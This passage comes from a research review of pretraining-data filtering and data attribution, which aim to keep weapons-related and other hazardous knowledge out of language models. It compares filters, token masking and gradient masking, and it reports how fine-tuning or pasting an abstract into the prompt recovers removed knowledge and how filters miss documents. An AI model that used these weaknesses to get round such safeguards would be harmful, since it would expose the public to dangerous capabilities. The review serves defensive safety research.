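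O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run it could run a longer one. They think good training data may be harder to obtain than compute, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and a collection of truly dangerous documents would require rarer expertise.

A later experiment found much less resistance to relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text amounting to 20% of the tokens in a collection of educational web pages and trained models of up to 1 billion weights on the rest. The largest model then needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, perhaps ten or twenty papers, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

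The twenty papers did not necessarily teach the filtered model medicine. It had just been trained on the same kind of text as the test, while the unfiltered model had been trained on web pages, so the filtered model could have caught up partly by learning how medical papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions, which is closer to what a developer cares about. Still, the two results show that resistance to fine-tuning can differ by a factor of thousands depending on how it is measured.

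Glarou and Jaggi also took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. This raised the number of tokens the largest model needed to catch up from 100,000 to 2.1 million, with almost no effect on how well it predicted general text. It hurt performance on biology questions somewhat more than filtering alone did.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit by adding documents with false information about biological threats to the annealing data. It didn't work, and in several tests the false documents raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

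### Information supplied in the prompt

To measure how well filtered models use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers about biological threats. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, while models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. Combining filtering and circuit breaking therefore protected against more attacks than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

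How much this matters depends on what the user already has. Someone who can find the right paper and paste it into a prompt could also read it, so the model adds less than if it supplied the information itself, though it could still explain the paper or combine it with others. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could give only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive documents.

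Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was more easily swayed by examples of compliance in the prompt. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular document. Similarly, Rosser and Lee failed to filter out most assistant behaviours by attribution.

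### Anthropic's experiments

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of finding it. The simplest searched for names from a list. Others used a small fine-tuned language model, or prompted the company's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a description of what counts as harmful.

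The researchers had no labelled documents for testing, so they had a language model write some by answering questions from WMDP and from harmless science exams. Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they used the small model for the first pass and tried Sonnet as a second check on the documents it flagged.

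The second check made the filter worse. Models pretrained on data filtered with both stages scored slightly higher on WMDP than models pretrained with no filter, whereas the small classifier alone lowered scores. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score to choose a filter and may have to pretrain models to compare the candidate filters.

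When Chen and colleagues filtered with only the small classifier at their chosen threshold, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because it removes a third of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop, though the results for mathematics were noisy. In each comparison, both models trained on the same number of examples, so less training doesn't explain the drop.

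The fall of 2.9 percentage points is small but well outside the reported error of 0.4 points on each score. The main weakness is that the unfiltered model knew so little to begin with. Chen and colleagues don't give the model's exact size or the share of the data they removed, and they leave the effect of later fine-tuning to future work.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one hazardous sentence also discards harmless text. An article about living conditions in a war zone might contain a short passage on how a disease spreads, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, instead classifies each token. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology.

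They tested two versions. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In token removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces each one so the model never sees it.

Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a language model whose internal activations other researchers had already broken down into thousands of features, each with a rough meaning. They found about 600 features that respond to medical content and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker signals, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which could process the full corpus with a small fraction of the compute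 used for pretraining.

The comparison used models with 521 million weights, trained with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. They measured the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The second number is probably an extrapolation, because computation in training runs like theirs grows roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest model used only about 900 times less than their largest.

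Other tests support the ranking, though not the exact size of the gap. After token filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams but did not get noticeably worse at science outside biology or at the humanities. A language model judged their answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect.

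Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering had trouble telling medical questions from others. A model may not need to know a subject to recognise it, since noticing unfamiliar words seems to have been enough here.

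### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Every filter misses some documents, and Rathi and Radford found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold helped but removed more harmless text. Losing that text hurt larger models less because they could learn more from what was left. Chen and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, suggest attribution as another way to choose what to filter.

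Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, take a different approach, which lets the model train on the hazardous text but confines what it learns to weights that the developer can delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training documents in three ways:

- Documents that are clearly on the subject update only the reserved weights.
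- Some documents that are clearly harmless train the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- All other documents, including uncertain ones, update the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method can tolerate missed documents because the reserved weights soon become the part of the model that handles the subject. Most of the update from an unlabelled document on that subject then goes to those weights too, whereas a document missed by an ordinary filter trains the whole model.

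Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The model's ability in Spanish rose quickly when data filtering missed even a few stories, but rose more slowly with gradient masking. The share of the learning that leaked out of the reserved weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

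They then tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. At the same performance on other subjects, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than a filter that deleted biology articles or a stricter one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 6% more computation to learn the other subjects equally well.

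It was no harder to reverse than strict filtering. The table shows how much biology text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

These numbers are hundreds of times larger than those in *DETER*. In this experiment the unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so a fine-tuned model couldn't match it just by learning the style of the text.

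Gradient masking is useful for dual-use subjects because a developer can keep the complete model for approved users and release a version with the reserved weights deleted. *Mark, Don't Erase* aims for similar control with one set of weights. It trains the model to reveal hazardous knowledge only when the developer's server places a special marker at the start of the answer, and to refuse otherwise. This can't protect an open-weight model, since anyone who runs it can insert the marker. It is still unclear whether gradient masking works at commercial scale, because the model it was tested on had only 254 million weights and was trained on an encyclopedia. The developer also has to build the method into the original training run.

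### What developers say they filter

By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Anthropic's post on its experiments gives more detail about the classifiers but doesn't say whether the company used the filter for any released Claude model.

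Some secrecy is understandable, because a full description of a filter for weapons knowledge would help people find the documents it removes. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post says the group could be fairly open about its filter because the target was only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues still did not release the documents they filtered out. A developer could publish the share of data removed and the resulting change in test scores without revealing much about what the removed documents contain.

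Safety filtering can also target material other than weapons knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus from which the developer removed sexual content, sensitive personal information and near-duplicate text. The report lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. Such rules are easy to state and apply when a database records each sequence's source organism, but web pages have no comparable label for hazardous knowledge.

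## Whether tracing single facts improves on topic filtering

A topic filter deletes many documents that would have taught a model nothing dangerous. Tracing looks only for documents that affect particular answers, so a developer could in principle delete far fewer. It might also find documents that don't look hazardous, such as a table of laboratory measurements with no alarming words.

Some evidence suggests that tracing can find examples that a text search misses. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in fine-tuning data by swapping one name for another, such as Google for Microsoft, then searched for the examples behind each false answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, a method that compares gradients found 63% of these examples in its top 50 results, while BM25, a text search method, found 31%. Comparing the model's internal activations, which takes less computation, did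 just as well as comparing gradients.

Tracing takes more work than a topic filter, though, because the developer has to train a model that learns the hazardous knowledge, score the corpus and then train again. Tracing also requires a list of dangerous facts, which a topic filter doesn't need.

A filter can also cover skills that no single fact captures, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. A developer could try to trace a skill with a varied set of questions, but the relevant documents may be too numerous and each one's effect too small. Rosser and Lee had this difficulty with most of the assistant habits they tried to remove. *Concept Influence* partly solves this by tracing a direction in the model's activations that represents a whole concept. The developer then doesn't need a separate query for every fact, but still has to find the right direction.

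### An illustration with invented error rates

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, of which 10,000 contain the hazardous knowledge. The rates in the first two rows are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Topic classifier | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents caught | 98% | 70% |
| Harmless documents flagged by mistake | 5% | 0.01% |
| Hazardous documents removed | 9,800 | 7,000 |
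| Harmless documents removed | 499,500 | 999 |
| All documents removed | 509,300 | 7,999 |
| Hazardous documents left | 200 | 3,000 |

The classifier removes 500 times as many harmless documents, and tracing leaves 15 times as many hazardous ones.

The classifier's rates are realistic, since the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used had the same recall on their test documents and deleted 8.42% of their corpus. The rates for tracing are probably too optimistic, because 70% recall requires the developer to have a query for everything hazardous in the corpus. If the queries cover only 60% of the hazardous material, recall falls to 42%, and 5,800 hazardous documents remain.

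The gap looks even wider when we count facts instead of documents. Suppose the 10,000 documents contain 500 facts, with 20 documents for each, and both methods miss documents at random. The chance of removing all 20 documents for a given fact is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, with the classifier and 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, with tracing. So the classifier would remove about 330 of the 500 facts from the corpus entirely, and tracing would probably remove none.

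In practice, a classifier's misses aren't random. A classifier that can't recognise tables will miss every document for a fact that appears only in tables, so it might remove all the documents for most facts and none for a few. Tracing leaves six documents per fact on average, and a model may also fail to learn a fact from that few, but nobody knows how many are safe to leave.

### Which mistakes cost more

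For hazardous knowledge, missing a dangerous document is usually worse than deleting a harmless one. One surviving protocol might supply the step that someone needs to cause mass harm, whereas losing harmless text makes the model somewhat less useful. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored almost as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

However, most of the 499,500 harmless documents deleted in the illustration would come from neighbouring subjects. If the corpus had a million documents on biology and medicine, the filter could delete nearly half of them. This would barely lower the model's score on a general test, but a vaccine researcher would notice the loss. A lower false positive rate is therefore worth having, as long as recall stays high.

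With ordinary facts, deleting too much is usually worse than missing a few documents. Little harm follows if some documents survive and the model still gives someone's old job title. But nobody would delete a whole topic to remove Marie Curie's birthplace, so the realistic alternative to tracing is a text search such as BM25.

A home address is an exception, since a single remaining page could expose it. But an address is a distinctive string of characters, so an exact search should find most copies with few mistakes, and the developer may not need gradients.

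### Attribution against safety classifiers

A literature search found no experiment that compared tracing with topic filtering on hazardous knowledge and retrained the model after each. The closest comparisons concern unsafe conversations and toxic language.

Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well different methods could find them. The attribution methods used 10 or 30 unsafe reference examples to search for training examples with similar effects. The team compared these methods with moderation classifiers, which are models built to recognise unsafe text. In a harder test, the harmless data also contained 66 to 121 refusals, in which an assistant declines an unsafe request.

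The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three datasets. This area is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one, and below 0.01 for a random ranking. LESS ranks examples by the angle between compressed gradients.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
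| OpenAI Moderation, a classifier | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| LESS, with Llama-3.2-1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, with Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS, with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The gradient methods beat the weakest classifiers, but their scores fell sharply once the data contained refusals. A refusal shares its subject and much of its style with an unsafe conversation, and the gradient methods often failed to distinguish the two. Safety guidance about a pathogen could cause the same errors. If so, the false positive rate of 0.01% in the illustration would be much too low.

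LESS was worse than WildGuard at finding unsafe examples overall, but removing the examples it ranked highest reduced unsafe compliance more after retraining. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples from training data that contained no refusals, then trained again. GPT-4o judged how often the models fully complied with unsafe requests. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the rate was 49.6% with nothing removed, 48.9% after removing WildGuard's choices and 40.7% after removing those of LESS. Models that had never trained on the unsafe examples complied 40.1% of the time, so the examples LESS ranked highest apparently caused most of the increase.

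The test was too small for this to be a strong argument for tracing. The published percentages are consistent with only 30, 10 and 30 prompts for the three datasets, each answered five times. Those are also the sizes of the reference sets, so the same prompts may have been used both to guide LESS and to measure its success. The results were also noisy. Removing examples chosen by activation similarity raised one model's rate from 60% to 74%.

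The results also depend on the queries. The methods in the table used reference answers from the unsafe datasets. When Jiao and colleagues used the model's own unsafe answers instead, the score for LESS on one dataset fell from 1.000 to 0.002. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, a developer can't avoid writing down dangerous answers by tracing the model's own answers instead.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) attributes part of the problem to neutral words. Unsafe text consists largely of ordinary words and harmless facts, so it resembles safe text. The paper's method reduces the contribution of this neutral content before comparing examples. According to the paper, the method outperformed the best existing methods, mostly moderation classifiers, at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety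 training) and gender bias.

The paper also points out that moderation classifiers recognise only the categories their makers defined, and that training one takes a lot of computation. Attribution needs only a small set of examples, so it could be useful when a new kind of harm appears that nobody has built a classifier for.

### Toxic text and token scores

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested deletion on a small pretraining corpus. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text. They then used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on a large set of toxic sentences, deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

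Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21%. A classifier called Detoxify did better on the same model and corpus. Replacing the documents it flagged with clean text lowered toxicity by 39% or 46%, depending on the measure, and did not raise perplexity. The comparison is biased towards the classifier, because Coalson and colleagues also used Detoxify to measure the toxicity of the model's output.

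They found that many of the highest-ranked documents owed their scores to punctuation and common words such as "the". Their method, IF-Guide, therefore makes several changes:

- It subtracts each token's influence on harmless sentences from its influence on toxic ones.
- It scores tokens separately and gives priority to documents that contain many high-scoring ones.
- It selects those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
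- During training, it penalises the model for predicting the selected tokens.

Coalson and colleagues added the penalty because removing the tokens wasn't enough, perhaps because the model could still learn from toxic text that the scores missed. The table shows how often at least one of 25 completions of a prompt was toxic.

| Training data | Pythia-160M, toxic | Pythia-160M, perplexity | Pythia-1B, toxic | Pythia-1B, perplexity |
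|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.0% | 25.8 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Filtered by word list | 39.0% | 25.6 | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Filtered by Detoxify | 30.4% | 25.6 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 5.4% | 26.8 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide has by far the largest effect, but it is unclear how much of that comes from attribution, because the two filters only withhold text while IF-Guide trains the model against it. Measuring attribution's contribution would require applying the same penalty to the text that Detoxify flags. IF-Guide also depends on Detoxify, which picked out the toxic sentences it uses as queries.

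The penalty harmed the larger model more, raising its perplexity by almost a fifth. Coalson and colleagues suspect that a billion tokens is too little training data for a model of that size and expect the damage to shrink with more data. The method might also behave differently on facts about pathogens, because toxic language is a habit rather than a body of knowledge.

### The nearest test on hazardous knowledge

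Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, address the question more directly. They took the 7-billion-weight model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strongly filtered data and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of biosecurity text. The model had known little about biosecurity beforehand, so fine-tuning must have supplied much of what it then knew about the subject. This avoids the saturation that complicates most fine-tuning tests.

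They used MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, to score every token by its effect on the robust WMDP biology questions. They then removed the top 10% of tokens and repeated the fine-tuning. The loss on the evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Tracing clearly beat random removal, but the effect was small. If the loss is measured on the correct answer, a rise of 0.062 lowers a probability of 50% to about 47%. The same questions also seem to have been used for both tracing and testing, so the scores may partly reflect those particular questions. Random removal is a weak baseline, and a topic classifier that removed the same 13 million tokens would have been a much better one. The test would also need to measure accuracy on other biology questions.

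Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment in which removing examples selected by attribution reduced misalignment at least as much as using WildGuard did. This agrees with the retraining results for LESS, but it again concerns behaviour rather than single facts.

### What it costs to score a corpus

Calculating a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on the document once, so scoring a whole corpus with the model a developer wants to clean up takes roughly as much as one pass of pretraining. Using a smaller model can reduce this. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on an H100 GPU to score a billion tokens with a 1-billion-weight model, but only 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some shortcuts in the arithmetic.

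O'Brien and colleagues' corpus had 550 billion tokens. Training their 6.9-billion-parameter model on it should take about 16,000 H100-hours, assuming six operations per parameter per token and 40% of the chip's peak speed. The other figures below are calculated from this estimate and the reported scoring speeds.

| Method | H100-hours | Share of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list and classifier | 130 | 0.83% |
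| EK-FAC, 160-million-weight model with shortcuts | 4,100 | 26% |
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-weight model | 80,000 | 500% |

These are rough estimates, and better software could lower the last one considerably. Using the small model to save compute may also work poorly for biology. Coalson and colleagues found it good enough to trace toxicity, but a model with 160 million weights has learned few facts about biology, so its gradients may reveal little about how a larger model learned them.

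Accuracy is a further problem. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on different subsets of a dataset and compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE (which approximates the same calculation from a few checkpoints), 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They suggest methods like MAGIC for filtering biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy matters most. But MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training, or 48,000 to 80,000 H100-hours here, even if the developer combines all the questions into one query.

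TrackStar stores gradients so that they can be reused across many queries. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* proposes using less compute by training an encoder whose text representations predict a document's influence. Topic filtering still takes less compute than either method, because a classifier needs no gradients.

### Combining tracing with a filter

Tracing may be most useful after a filter has removed most of the hazardous documents. The developer trains a small model on the filtered corpus, asks it hazardous questions and traces only the answers it still gets right. In the illustration, the filter leaves 200 hazardous documents among about 9.5 million. With the same invented rates, tracing would find 140 of them and flag 949 harmless ones. Experts could read all 1,089 flagged documents in a few weeks and delete the hazardous ones, which would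 leave 60 in the corpus.

This assumes that tracing is as good at finding the documents the filter missed as at finding the rest. Both methods might miss documents in unusual formats. But tracing may also work better after filtering. Yu and colleagues found that most gradient methods had much better recall when only one document taught a fact than when fifty did, and a filter that removes 98% of the documents would reduce fifty to one.

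Attribution can also help correct a filter's labels. A developer could compute influence scores for a small sample of the corpus and have experts examine the documents where the scores and the classifier disagree. The developer would then add the corrected labels to the classifier's training data, without having to compute gradients for the full corpus.

MATES, one of the methods in DATE-LM, uses a small model that learns to predict influence. Jiao and colleagues used it to choose pretraining data for general ability, and it performed about as well as direct gradient comparison. The whole process took 1.13 times the compute of training on randomly chosen data, while the gradient method took 11 times. A simple classifier for educational text took 1.07 times and did about as well or slightly better, so influence scores don't always improve much on a good classifier.

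The third use is to restore harmless documents that the filter deleted. This needs fewer scores than a search for missed documents, since only the deleted 5% of the corpus has to be scored. But because tracing has low recall, if the developer put back every deleted document that it failed to flag, 2,940 hazardous documents would return along with nearly all the harmless ones.

A more cautious rule would restore only the lowest-scoring half of the deleted documents. If 1% of the deleted hazardous documents fall in that half, the developer would recover about 250,000 harmless documents but also restore 98 hazardous ones, raising the number of hazardous documents in the corpus from 200 to 298. Whether that is acceptable depends on the hazard, and the developer would need a labelled sample of the low-scoring documents to check the 1% figure.
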